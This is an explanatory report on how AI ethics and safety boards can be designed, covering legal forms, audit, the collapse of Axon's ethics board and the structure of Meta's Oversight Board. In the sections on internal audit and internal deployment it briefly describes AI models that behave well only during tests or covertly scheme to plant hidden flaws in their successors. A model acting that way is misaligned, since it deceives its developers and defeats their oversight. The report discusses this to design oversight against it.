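# How to design an AI ethics or safety board: research proposals and what developers have adopted

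## What an AI ethics or safety board is and who has proposed designs for one

An AI ethics or safety board is a standing group that advises, monitors or constrains an AI company on ethical questions and risks to the public. Some boards sit inside the company and others outside it. Most can only give advice, while a few can make decisions that are legally binding on the company. By 2019 Microsoft, Google and Axon, a maker of police equipment, had each set one up. The results have been uneven, and Google closed its external council a week after announcing it.

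Researchers, consultants and think tanks have published blueprints for such boards. These set out the choices a founder has to make and the arguments for each option. The choices include what the board is responsible for, who sits on it, how it votes and who pays for it.

### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The directors have the legal authority to govern the company. They set strategy, oversee risk, and appoint or dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company day to day with the other executives. Each director owes the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with loyalty and care. Directors usually serve part-time and delegate much of the detailed work to committees of directors, which deal with matters such as audit, risk or executives' pay.

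Some AI companies have become public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

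Shareholders can in principle check a board of directors by replacing it, but Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) note in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* that this seldom happens. They cite a count of 205 campaigns by activist investors in 2019, which won 76 board seats. At Facebook and at Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders held a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares, so they could outvote all the other shareholders combined. Shareholders can also pass resolutions, but these generally do not bind the company. In 2019 some of Amazon's shareholders proposed that it stop selling facial recognition to government agencies. Amazon tried to prevent the vote and the US securities regulator overruled it, but the proposal failed.

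Directors who do want to weigh risks to the public get much of their information about the company from the executives they supervise. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) argue in *How to design an AI ethics board* that directors therefore need an independent ally in the company. Internal audit, the staff who check whether the company's controls work, can be that ally, and an ethics board could add another check.

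Directors also often lack knowledge of AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites one survey in which two-thirds of directors said their boards did not know enough about AI, and another in which only 26% reported discussing it at every meeting. The surveys cover many kinds of companies. Directors of a company that trains AI models presumably know more, but they still depend on its executives for information.

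### Four kinds of oversight body

"Oversight body" is an umbrella term for any standing group that checks an AI company's conduct. Companies use the words "council", "committee" and "board" loosely, so a body's name is a poor guide to its powers. Who its members are and where their power comes from are better guides.

An internal council consists of employees. Microsoft's AETHER Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) had 20 members, according to Schuett and colleagues. It advised Microsoft's leadership and invited engineers into its working groups. Employees know whom to ask and how the company really makes decisions. But senior managers can dissolve the council whenever they like.

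A committee of directors is part of a company's board and has whatever authority the full board delegates to it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model's release, is the best-known example among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

An external board under contract belongs to a separate legal entity, and the contract requires the company to follow the board's decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what Facebook and Instagram may remove or must restore, works this way. Outsiders feel less pressure from the company's internal incentives, but they see only public information and what the company chooses to share.

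A trust that holds shares acts through ordinary company law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The trustees influence the company mainly by choosing these directors.

One company can have several of these at once, and the labels are sometimes misleading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' written safety policies, includes a developer whose "Frontier AI Governance Board" consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. All four work for the company, so this "board" is an internal council.

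### The blueprints of 2019 and 2021

The earliest of the main blueprints is Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*. Steven Tiell of the consulting firm Accenture wrote it with Ronald Sandler and John Basl, two philosophers at Northeastern's Ethics Institute. The Wall Street Journal reported in *How to Build an AI Ethics Committee* (2019) that the blueprint would be released on August 30, 2019. It is meant for any organisation that collects data or uses AI, such as hospitals and banks.

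Tiell, Sandler and Basl found no data or AI ethics committee with an established record of working well, so they worked by analogy with older committees, chiefly the institutional review boards that oversee research on human subjects in the United States. Regulators created that system after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and research under a board's authority may not begin without its approval.

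Oversight committees for embryonic stem-cell research are a less familiar comparison that may fit AI companies better. In 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for this research but wrote no ethical rules for it. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, convened experts to draft guidelines. These guidelines led to the oversight committees, which no federal law required.

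The analogy is weakest on standards, because law largely sets the criteria for a review board, while an AI ethics committee has to work out its own. The Northeastern University report therefore explains at length how to turn a value into a rule. For example, a bank that values fairness might adopt the principle of not treating applicants differently because of their names or neighbourhoods, and then commit to telling each applicant which factors decided the case.

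The report sorts the founder's questions into five groups:

- the committee's function in the organisation
- the ethical content that guides it
- its composition
- its position and powers
- its procedures

The paper recommends no particular form of committee. The possible powers it describes range from voluntary consultation to halting a product launch. It also suggests auditing a committee by submitting test cases to it, which would produce direct evidence of whether the committee works. It gives no example of an organisation that had tried this.

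Two years later, Cihon and colleagues took a wider view in the journal *Information*. They surveyed nine types of actors who can influence how a company handles AI. The three inside the company are managers, workers and investors. The six outside it are partners and competitors (counted as one type), industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments. They illustrated the survey with cases and wrote it for both scholars and people trying to change companies.

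That paper covers ethics boards only briefly, as one of several structures that management can create. The cases suggest that this is because pressure on a company can come from elsewhere. Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to classify drone video, after a leak to the press and an open letter signed by more than 3,000 employees. Similar letters at Microsoft and Amazon failed, so employee pressure is no more dependable than a board.

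The three authors judged the record of dedicated ethics structures as mixed. They cited Axon, where management accepted the ethics board's advice against selling facial recognition to the police, as a success and Google's short-lived council as a failure. They did not assess which of the opportunities they listed were feasible or desirable. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, a note from Baum's own institute, says the paper is valuable as a survey of the field. The note also corrects the paper's claim that corporate AI researchers publish more than academic ones, when academic researchers in fact publish substantially more.

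### The five questions of Schuett, Reuel and Carlier

In April 2023, Jonas Schuett and Alexis Carlier of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Anka Reuel of Stanford University posted the most detailed design as a preprint. They wrote for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and narrowed the board's purpose to reducing risk, which they define as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. They care mainly about threats to the lives and physical safety of large groups of people, and much less about lawsuits or bad publicity for the company. The Accenture and Northeastern report was the most important earlier work for their purposes, but they found that it lacked both breadth and depth.

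Schuett and colleagues organise the design of a board around five questions:

1. What responsibilities should the board have? Their candidates include advising the directors, overseeing releases and receiving complaints from whistleblowers.
2. What should its legal structure be? It can be part of the company or a separate entity, with or without committees of its own.
3. Who should sit on it? This covers appointment, removal, numbers, expertise, working hours and pay.
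4. How should it make decisions, and should they bind the company?
5. What resources does it need, in money, information and outside expertise?

For each question, they list options, give examples where available, and discuss how each option would affect the board's ability to reduce risk. They conclude that no single design fits every company, because most choices depend on context. They also conclude that having a board is not enough, since most of its value comes from the members' willingness and ability to pursue its mission. They add that apparent formalities matter, because a board may be unable to act if a decision needs too many votes or too many members present.

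They also conclude that ethics boards serve no function that some other part of a company does not already serve, and mostly support, complement or duplicate existing efforts. They defend the duplication as an extra layer of safety where the stakes are high. That defense holds only if the other layers stay as strong as before. They worry that staff who rely on the board might assess risks less thoroughly, but think clear expectations and good incentives could limit the problem.

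The evidence for all this is thin, as it was for the two earlier works. It consists of reasoning about options, comparisons with other industries, and a handful of real boards. The table of board sizes has five entries, two of them from Axon. None of the three works compares similar companies with and without a board, or follows one design across many companies. A single case is weak evidence, as Axon shows. Its board was the success story of 2021, but in June 2022 nine of the eleven members resigned because the company had announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

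The journal version of February 2024 keeps the preprint's five questions and four conclusions but makes substantial changes elsewhere, including to the definition of an ethics board. The preprint defined one as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. The journal version adds to this definition that the body advises and monitors the board of directors and its committees on ethical matters.

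The list of responsibilities also changed. The 2023 list had six, including supporting risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. The main text in 2024 has five, all taken from existing boards. Two are new: taking measures against extreme risks and selecting members of the company's board of directors. The preprint had mentioned the power to appoint directors only as an idea for further research, but by the time of the journal version, Anthropic's trust was a working example. The trust also changed the paper's account of legal force. The preprint named Meta's Oversight Board as the only ethics board able to make binding decisions, and the journal version now argues that rights attached to shares are easier to enforce than contractual rights.

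### Blueprints from 2025 and 2026

Later designs tend to give boards narrower tasks and more power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) deals with models used inside the company, which a board concerned only with public releases would miss. A company can use a powerful model internally, for instance to automate its own AI research, long before any customer sees it. The paper proposes two groups to oversee such use. An Internal Deployment Team of employees tests the model, restricts access to it and writes a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board then decides whether the company may use the model internally and, if so, who may use it and for what.

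The overseeing board could consist of independent experts whom the company appoints or, once models bear on national security, of government officials. The proposal still relies heavily on analogy to the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides. A footnote cites the fate of OpenAI's previous board of directors as an example of why an external board is no guarantee if others can disband or overrule it.

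*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) goes further by replacing the private company with a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work). An act of Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal authority to permit or forbid what the project does. The board would therefore depend on legislation rather than a company's consent.

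In *Designing AI Governance Structures*, Spink and Davis (2025) describe two choices for ordinary companies that use AI: whether to create a new body or adapt an existing one, and whether to centralise authority. They too conclude that no single model suits every organisation, but they think many large organisations should start with a dedicated, centralised body.

Spink and Davis also include survey data, which the earlier blueprints lacked. In an Australian survey, 33% of 418 respondents said their organisation had a dedicated AI board or committee, compared with 55% of 1,808 respondents in a global survey. In another survey, organisations with an AI governance committee reported fewer problems when developing AI systems. This is the closest any of these works comes to comparing organisations with and without a committee, but it is weak evidence. Spink and Davis note that organisations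 with larger governance programmes are more likely to have a committee, so the extra staff and money may explain the difference.

By the end of 2025, there were enough written policies to grade. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the developer with the four-member governance board 90% on having a management-level risk committee and 0% on naming who is responsible for each risk. The scores are based on quotations from the developer's policy, so they measure what it has put in writing.

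In 2026, proposals turned to bodies that would oversee the whole industry. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. A podcast from the legal-affairs publication Lawfare compared it to FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. A separate proposal in Lawfare would put a nonprofit board in charge of such an organisation, with a federal agency to confirm its members and approve its rules. It argues that the president could not remove this board, but can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. It also warns that established companies would have an incentive to shape the membership rules in their own favour.

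The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* is more sceptical of boards of any kind. It argues that choosing the right board members has never been enough, so it proposes that outside institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, evaluate models directly.

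## Deciding what the board is responsible for and how it fits with other checks

A founder first has to decide what the board is for. Schuett and colleagues divide a board's responsibilities into its purpose (what it aims to achieve), its rights (what it can do) and its duties (what it must do). A company normally writes these into the board's charter or bylaws. The board needs rights so that it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, and duties because it may otherwise never use those rights.

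Google DeepMind's two internal councils, as the company described them in 2023, have mandates that differ in precision. The Responsibility and Safety Council upholds the company's AI principles and recommends whether a model's development or deployment should go ahead, and on what conditions. The AGI Safety Council works with it to protect the company's systems and research against extreme risks from much more powerful AI in the future. An engineer can tell roughly when to go to the first council because it advises on a specific decision, but the second council's mandate is only a goal, which leaves unclear which matters to bring to it and when.

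### What each responsibility requires

Advising leadership is the easiest responsibility for a company to grant. The ethics board might comment on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships with the military, or new investors who care more about profit than the company's mission. For this to reduce risk, the ethics board needs direct access to the directors, preferably to a committee that deals with risk. The directors must care about the advice, have enough expertise to understand it, and have someone to act on it, such as a chief risk officer. An ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything, so advice works best at companies that already take risk seriously, which are probably not the ones that need it most.

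Reviewing development and release gives the board a specific decision to influence. It could assess a model's risks itself, check an assessment by the company's staff, or commission one from outsiders. It could also set general rules, such as staged release, in which the company releases a smaller model first and larger ones only if nobody seriously misuses it. Board members need the skill and time to interpret test results, and they need those results before the company commits to a launch date. Schuett and colleagues would have the board review research papers as well as models, because other people can misuse published findings.

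Interpreting principles means deciding what a phrase such as "be socially beneficial", one of Google's AI principles, requires in a particular case. A board might decide that releasing a model that is easy to misuse would violate the principle. The board's interpretation matters more if the company treats it as binding and has published the principles, so that outsiders can hold the company to them. Otherwise, interpreting principles can become "ethics washing", the use of ethical language mainly for publicity.

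A board's ability to guard against extreme risks depends on what it can find out. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, describes how information about dangerous capabilities reached OpenAI's directors at the time. A Preparedness Team studied the models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and directors. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the directors, and nothing protected the members from removal. If the team found a risk that the group did not consider a real problem, the group could recommend doing nothing. The directors therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information they needed to check the chief executive. Caputo proposes that directors ratify appointments to such groups, and that companies protect members from dismissal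 and set aside money for their work. A board responsible for extreme risks should at least have the right to question model testers without going through management.

An ethics or safety board that chooses the company's directors needs a legal right to elect them, like the one Anthropic's trust holds. It does not need to follow each release, but it must know enough about the company to judge whether those directors are doing their job.

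In their 2023 preprint, Schuett and colleagues also suggest that a board could receive complaints from whistleblowers. For example, an engineer might find a severe safety flaw and have a manager who threatens to fire them for mentioning it. A board independent of management but bound by confidentiality could take the case to the directors without spreading dangerous technical details. Employees would have to know about this route and trust it, and at least one board member would need experience with such cases. Schuett and colleagues think the idea is promising but warn that a board could easily make things worse.

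### The three lines model

In other industries, much of this work already belongs to someone. The three lines model is a scheme for dividing risk management among a company's staff. Its origins are unclear, but it became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began recommending it to banks. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, works out how AI companies could use the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association:

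1. The people who build a product also manage its risks. At an AI company these are the researchers and product managers. They identify ways in which a model could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and reduce it, for instance by restricting access to the model. Responsibility runs upward from the head of a project to an executive such as the chief technology officer.
2. Risk, legal and compliance staff help the product teams and challenge them. They supply expertise, draft policies and keep track of measures such as the number of incidents.
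3. Internal auditors assess whether the product teams and the risk staff are doing this work effectively. They report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, and take no part in building products or managing their risks.

Suppose a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. The research team tests the model and adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The risk staff check whether the tests cover the right dangers and whether the filter meets the company's threshold. The internal auditors examine how the company chooses its tests and whether anyone explained away a bad result. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how much to trust that estimate.

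The main attraction is that a clear division of work keeps two teams from each assuming that the other is dealing with a risk. But critics point out that product teams have often had incentives to put profit before safety, and that risk staff may work too closely with them or lack the skill to challenge them. Several layers of checking can also create a false sense of security, because everyone can assume that someone else will catch the problem. And each team may see only what the team before it chooses to show. An ethics board adds another layer, so these last two objections apply to it as well.

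The model is widely used, but the evidence that it works is weak. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. However, the survey was small and measured only perceptions, and AI companies differ from most multinationals.

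### Internal audit for AI companies

In 2022 the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors, but the auditors mostly neglected AI's risks to society. Smaller research companies such as OpenAI did not seem to have any. Schuett advised the big companies to train some of their existing auditors in AI, and the research companies to create an audit team or give the job to at least one person.

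Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers need internal auditors, in large part because their own safety tests have weaknesses. A company may never test for a particular capability, and a model may behave differently in the world than it did in the laboratory. The people who build a model often run the tests too, which gives them a reason to interpret worrying results generously. A model might also learn to behave well only during tests. Auditors could look for these problems and report them to the directors.

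Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the written policy that sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. These frameworks contain commitments to pause if safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend the staff's meetings, interview them and read their documents.

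Schuett acknowledges that audits might delay a release by weeks or months, though he thinks the delay could be in the company's interest. Senior managers can also gain informal influence over auditors, regardless of formal reporting lines, and few people understand both auditing and AI.

His article leaves open how to set up an audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question and distinguishes audits by what the auditor examines. An audit of a model checks its dangerous capabilities and safeguards. This gives the most direct evidence about risk, but it is expensive and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems checks, for example, who can access an unreleased model and whether staff would notice an attack. An audit of governance examines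 who makes decisions and whether warnings reach those people.

Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but these audits can be badly misleading on their own. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had failed to patch known vulnerabilities. An ethics board that only reads policies and interviews executives could miss a similar failure, so it also needs some evidence from technical tests.

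Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees can then handle the most sensitive material, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. Annual audits suit governance, but the fastest-changing technical controls may need auditing more often. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the checks developers commissioned covered company-wide governance as well as narrow technical questions.

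### Where a board adds something and where it duplicates

If a company already has good internal auditors, an ethics board that reviews its risk management adds little. If the company has none, Schuett and colleagues think the board could add a lot, because otherwise nobody may be looking for practices that work only on paper. But the job takes a lot of time and expertise that most ethics board members lack. An independent board could form a working group to act as the company's internal auditors, as Schuett suggested in 2022. A board that meets a few times a year could more realistically press the company to hire internal auditors.

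The case for a board is stronger for questions of judgment. Auditors can establish that a company tested a model as its policy requires, but someone still has to decide whether the policy is strict enough and how much risk the company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Executives and directors normally make those decisions, and they have commercial reasons to accept more risk. Outside board members with no stake in the launch can bring a different view, which a board of employees is less likely to do.

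A board with its own sources may also notice if senior managers have gained influence over internal audit. Some duplication between the board and the auditors is therefore useful, but directors who receive many uncoordinated reports can suffer from what auditors call "assurance fatigue". They might also read a favourable report on the company's safety framework without learning that the company has never implemented parts of it. Schuett recommends that the different checkers use the same terms and thresholds, share their results and, where appropriate, write joint reports. For a founder, this means deciding at the start which audit reports the ethics board will receive and who will receive the board's findings.

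### What experts supported in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 people from these companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between April 26 and May 8, 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements, 20 of them optional. On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement. The figures for governance were:

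| Practice | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outside audits of governance | 86.5% | 37 |
| Internal audit team reporting to the directors | 86.3% | 51 |
| Risk committee of directors | 81.1% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 |
| Treating internal use of models like external release | 77.8% | 36 |
| Company-wide risk management framework | 56.9% | 51 |

The figure for a company-wide framework is low mostly because respondents were unfamiliar with the idea. A quarter chose "I don't know", and only 5.9% disagreed. The researchers found no public evidence that the companies had a risk committee of directors, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team at the time.

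None of the survey's 50 statements was about an ethics or safety board. When the researchers asked what was missing, two respondents suggested some kind of internal review board, and one suggested independent advisory boards on safety and ethics. The survey is therefore evidence of support for the structures around such a board, but it provides almost no evidence about the board itself.

General statements that don't specify who would do what are also easy to agree with. The researchers chose whom to invite and did not ask respondents to explain their answers. About half of the respondents worked at the companies in question, and on average they agreed with the statements more than the academics or people from civil society did. So opposition from the companies' own safety and governance experts was probably not the main obstacle, at least in 2023.

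### Models that only employees use

Most board mandates focus on release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies' legal obligations also mostly begin when they offer a system to outsiders. Public criticism does not help with internal use either, because the public cannot see it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Apollo Research, proposes an oversight board to fill this gap. Apollo tests models for deception, and one of its main concerns is "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company used a scheming model to automate its AI research, the model could put hidden flaws into its successors while appearing safe.

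Under the proposal, the company first writes down which test results would trigger restrictions on internal use. Qualified experts then check the model for scheming before the board decides on access. For example, the board might give security researchers full access and the sales team no access. The company could also limit how much critical code the model writes on its own.

Under Apollo Research's proposal, the board's work would continue after approval. It could review usage daily, check access permissions after a near miss, and ask the Internal Deployment Team for updates when employees find new uses for the model. Logs and automatic alerts would show when someone had broken the rules. The board would also make sure that employees with access know what the model can do, and that government agencies receive information when national security is at stake. The public would get only an outline,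 partly to avoid encouraging a race between companies.

This is much more specific than a mandate to "oversee safety", but the authors call it a first prototype. A board of part-time outside experts would also struggle to carry out daily reviews. It would depend on the company's own team for most of its information, much as OpenAI's directors did in Caputo's account. Under the proposal, the board could partly offset this by demanding an outside assessment, and an independent third party could run a whistleblower channel that reports to the board.

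### Axon's board and the taser drone

Axon's ethics board shows what can happen when a company agrees to consult a board but can ignore that agreement. The board advised Axon on the ethics of its products. Its members knew that Axon could reject their advice, and it sometimes did. But Axon followed the board's advice to keep facial recognition off its body cameras, and it withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected.

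Axon first mentioned a taser-armed drone to the board more than a year before the board collapsed, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a press release from the group that provided the board's staff support. Police could use the drone where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. A few weeks before the collapse, the board voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot study. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need, and they had begun a public report.

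On June 2, 2022, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a quite different plan to develop taser-equipped drones and station them in advance in schools and other public places, where cameras and AI-powered surveillance would activate them. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could also ram an attacker if the taser failed. For years, the board had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance.

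Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on June 6. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that Axon had "bypassed" its commitment to consult them. Before the announcement, they had pleaded with the company to pull back, so Axon knew they objected, but it had not put the new plan through the board's process. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), chief executive Rick Smith argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. Axon halted the project as the members left.

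Nine people resigned in all accounts, but the reported size of the board varies. Schuett and colleagues put it at eleven members, Fortune at twelve and the Policing Project's press release at thirteen. Twelve members took part in the board's vote, so eleven is too low for that time. Thirteen is the most credible figure because it comes from the group that worked with the board, and it fits the vote if one member was absent or abstained.

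A rule requiring Axon to consult the board about each new product might not have covered this case, because Axon could have replied that the board had already considered a taser drone. The new plan changed how the drones would be used, placing them in schools instead of with police officers and relying on constant surveillance. A better rule would have required consultation whenever Axon changed where a product would operate, who would control it or what data it would collect. It would also have required that consultation to happen before any public announcement, because a company finds it much harder to change a plan it has already promoted.

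The same problem arises with AI models, which companies often update after release. In the 2023 survey, 80.4% of respondents agreed that companies should treat significant updates like new models, but 13.7% disagreed, one of the highest levels of disagreement for any statement.

Even the better trigger would only have guaranteed the board a hearing, and Axon could still have gone ahead. But the members would have had time to vote on the actual plan, and Axon would have had to reject their advice knowingly. In late 2022 Axon announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council with the narrower task of giving feedback on a limited number of products.

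### A sample mandate

A mandate for an advisory board at a frontier developer might read:

> 1. The Board's purpose is to reduce the risk that the Company's models and research cause serious harm to people outside the Company.
> 2. The Company shall consult the Board in writing at least 30 days before it (a) releases a new model, or lets employees use one that is substantially more capable than those already in use; (b) significantly changes a model's capabilities, safeguards, users, setting or sources of data; or (c) publicly announces a plan to do any of these things. The Company may make an urgent security fix first, but shall inform the Board within two days.
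> 3. The Board shall give written advice within 20 days. The Company shall not proceed until it has received the advice or the 20 days have passed. Before the Company acts against the advice, the chief executive shall give written reasons to the Board and the board of directors.
> 4. The Board may see all safety test results, question the employees who ran the tests, and report directly to the board of directors.
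> 5. Each year, internal audit shall check whether the Company consulted the Board whenever clause 2 required it, and shall report any failure to the board of directors.

Each company would need to adjust the periods to its own circumstances. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so 30 days is more than a quarter of the usual interval. A company that finds 30 days too long could shorten the period or show the board early test results while training continues. The last clause matters because a board cannot easily find out that nobody consulted it.

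Several signs suggest that a mandate is too vague:

- It asks the board to "support" or "promote" responsible AI without naming any decision that the board should influence.
- Management alone decides which matters are important enough to bring to the board.
- It covers "new products" but not updates, new uses or models that only employees use.
- It sets no deadline, so the company can consult the board the evening before a launch.
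- It gives the board and internal audit the same task without stating who does what.
- Two people who apply it to the Axon drone disagree about whether the company had to consult the board.

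## Choosing a legal form and making decisions enforceable

When Axon broke its commitment to consult its ethics board, the members could do little except resign. Whether a board can do more depends largely on its legal form. A decision is binding if the company has a legal duty to follow it, and enforceable only if someone can also get a court to enforce that duty. An advisory board's decisions are neither, while those of Meta's Oversight Board are binding but might be hard to enforce.

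### The available forms

The simplest form is a management committee, an internal council that senior managers can dissolve at will. It has no legal existence apart from the company, so it cannot sue the company.

Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, allows only directors to sit on a board committee. The full board can normally vote to take back powers it has delegated. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their fiduciary duty, but judges rarely overrule a business decision that directors made in good faith and with proper information. Directors can demand company documents, but only if they know the documents exist. Caputo argued in Lawfare that independent committees have proved ineffective when they operate only at board level, and that a company also needs independent safety functions within its teams.

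An outside nonprofit or company is a separate legal person, so it can sign a contract with the developer and sue over a breach. Schuett and colleagues outline three versions, in which the reviewers can be the outside body's own directors, work for it under contract, or have contracts with the developer. The last version is much less independent, because the developer could end the contracts of reviewers it dislikes. In all three, the developer can refuse to renew its agreement with the outside body.

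A purpose trust can own that outside company. Its trustees hold property for a stated purpose rather than for named beneficiaries, who in an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees misuse it. Delaware allows noncharitable purpose trusts and sets no time limit on them (Business Law Today, 2019). Founders can also divide the work among several trustees and alter or, in some cases, eliminate their fiduciary duties. A founder who wants trustees to defend the purpose should leave those duties in place.

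A trust can instead hold special shares in the developer, as Anthropic's does, and go to court as a shareholder.

A nonprofit parent also controls a company through its directors, but OpenAI's experience in November 2023 showed that legal authority may achieve little on its own. The directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Even if a court had upheld the dismissal, it could not have made the employees stay. An unusual advantage of this form in the United States is that a state attorney general can sue to protect a nonprofit's charitable assets, even if its directors would rather not.

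Finally, the developer's charter could give an outside body a right, such as a veto over certain releases. Schuett and colleagues knew of no company that had done this. Together, directors and shareholders can amend a charter, so the outside body would also need a veto over changes to the clause granting that right.

The table compares the forms under US law, and particularly Delaware's. The details depend on how the founder drafts the documents.

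| Form | Who can dissolve it | Who can sue if the company ignores it | What a court would probably order | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management committee | Senior managers | Usually nobody | Nothing | Fast and informal |
| Committee of directors | Full board of directors | Shareholders, for breach of fiduciary duty | Compensation to the company, or occasionally an order to stop | Fast once the directors know what to request |
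| Outside nonprofit or company under contract | Its own directors or owners; the developer can let the contract lapse | The outside body | Compensation, or compliance if the contract is precise | Slow unless the contract sets deadlines |
| Purpose trust that owns a service company | Trustees, within the trust's terms | The service company, under its contract | The same as for any other contract | Slow unless the contract sets deadlines |
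| Trust holding special shares | Whoever the trust agreement and charter allow | Trustees, as shareholders | Recognition of the directors they elected | Fast for those directors, slower for the trustees |
| Nonprofit parent | Its own directors, under state supervision | The nonprofit, as shareholder; the attorney general, over charitable assets | Recognition of its votes, or protection of the assets | Fast if it shares directors with the company |
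| Right in the company's charter | Directors and shareholders, by amendment | Shareholders, and the outside body if the charter allows it | An order to stop, or a ruling that the act was invalid | Whatever the charter requires |

### How Meta's Oversight Board is put together

Meta, then called Facebook, built its Oversight Board from a trust, a service company and several contracts. The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) and the board's other founding documents describe five parts:

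1. Facebook created a Delaware purpose trust on October 16, 2019, and put money into it.
2. The trust owns a limited liability company (LLC), which came into existence the next day, according to Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019).
3. Six individual trustees manage the LLC. A professional trust company invests the trust's money and makes payments at their direction. Facebook selected the first six individual trustees, according to Lawfare.
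4. The LLC signs contracts with the board's members and employs its staff, separately from Facebook, as Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) explained. The board had 20 members in July 2026.
5. The LLC also has a contract with Meta, under which the members review its content decisions.

Under this structure, Meta does not employ the people who judge its decisions, and it cannot revoke the trust. But it kept a veto over several important changes. The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement, liquidate the LLC, create another company or move the trust's assets to a similar trust. Amending the board's charter requires the consent of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board's members.

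Meta's veto makes it harder for the trustees to close the board, but it also lets Meta block reforms that would strengthen the board. An amendment from Facebook (2020) lets the company give up its consent powers or assign them to someone else. A founder could give the veto to an independent body from the start.

The trust agreement lets Meta, on 30 days' notice, take back any or all of the trust's assets in exchange for property of equal value. The trustees decide whether the values are equal. The clause exists so that US tax law treats Meta as the owner of the assets. Read literally, it also covers the service company (the LLC), so a new agreement based on this one should exclude that company from the exchange.

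An irrevocable trust can also run out of money. With one narrow exception, the trust agreement does not oblige Meta or anyone else to add funds. Unless another agreement obliges it to pay, Meta could therefore let the board shrink and eventually close for lack of money while the trust remained legally intact.

### Which of the board's decisions bind Meta

The board's rulings on individual pieces of content bind Meta, while its recommendations about Meta's policies only oblige the company to respond, according to the Oversight Board (2026). In June 2023, for example, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

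*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, reports more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has at least partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations. That is a good record for advice, but the figure does not show how many were adopted in full or which changes Meta would have made anyway.

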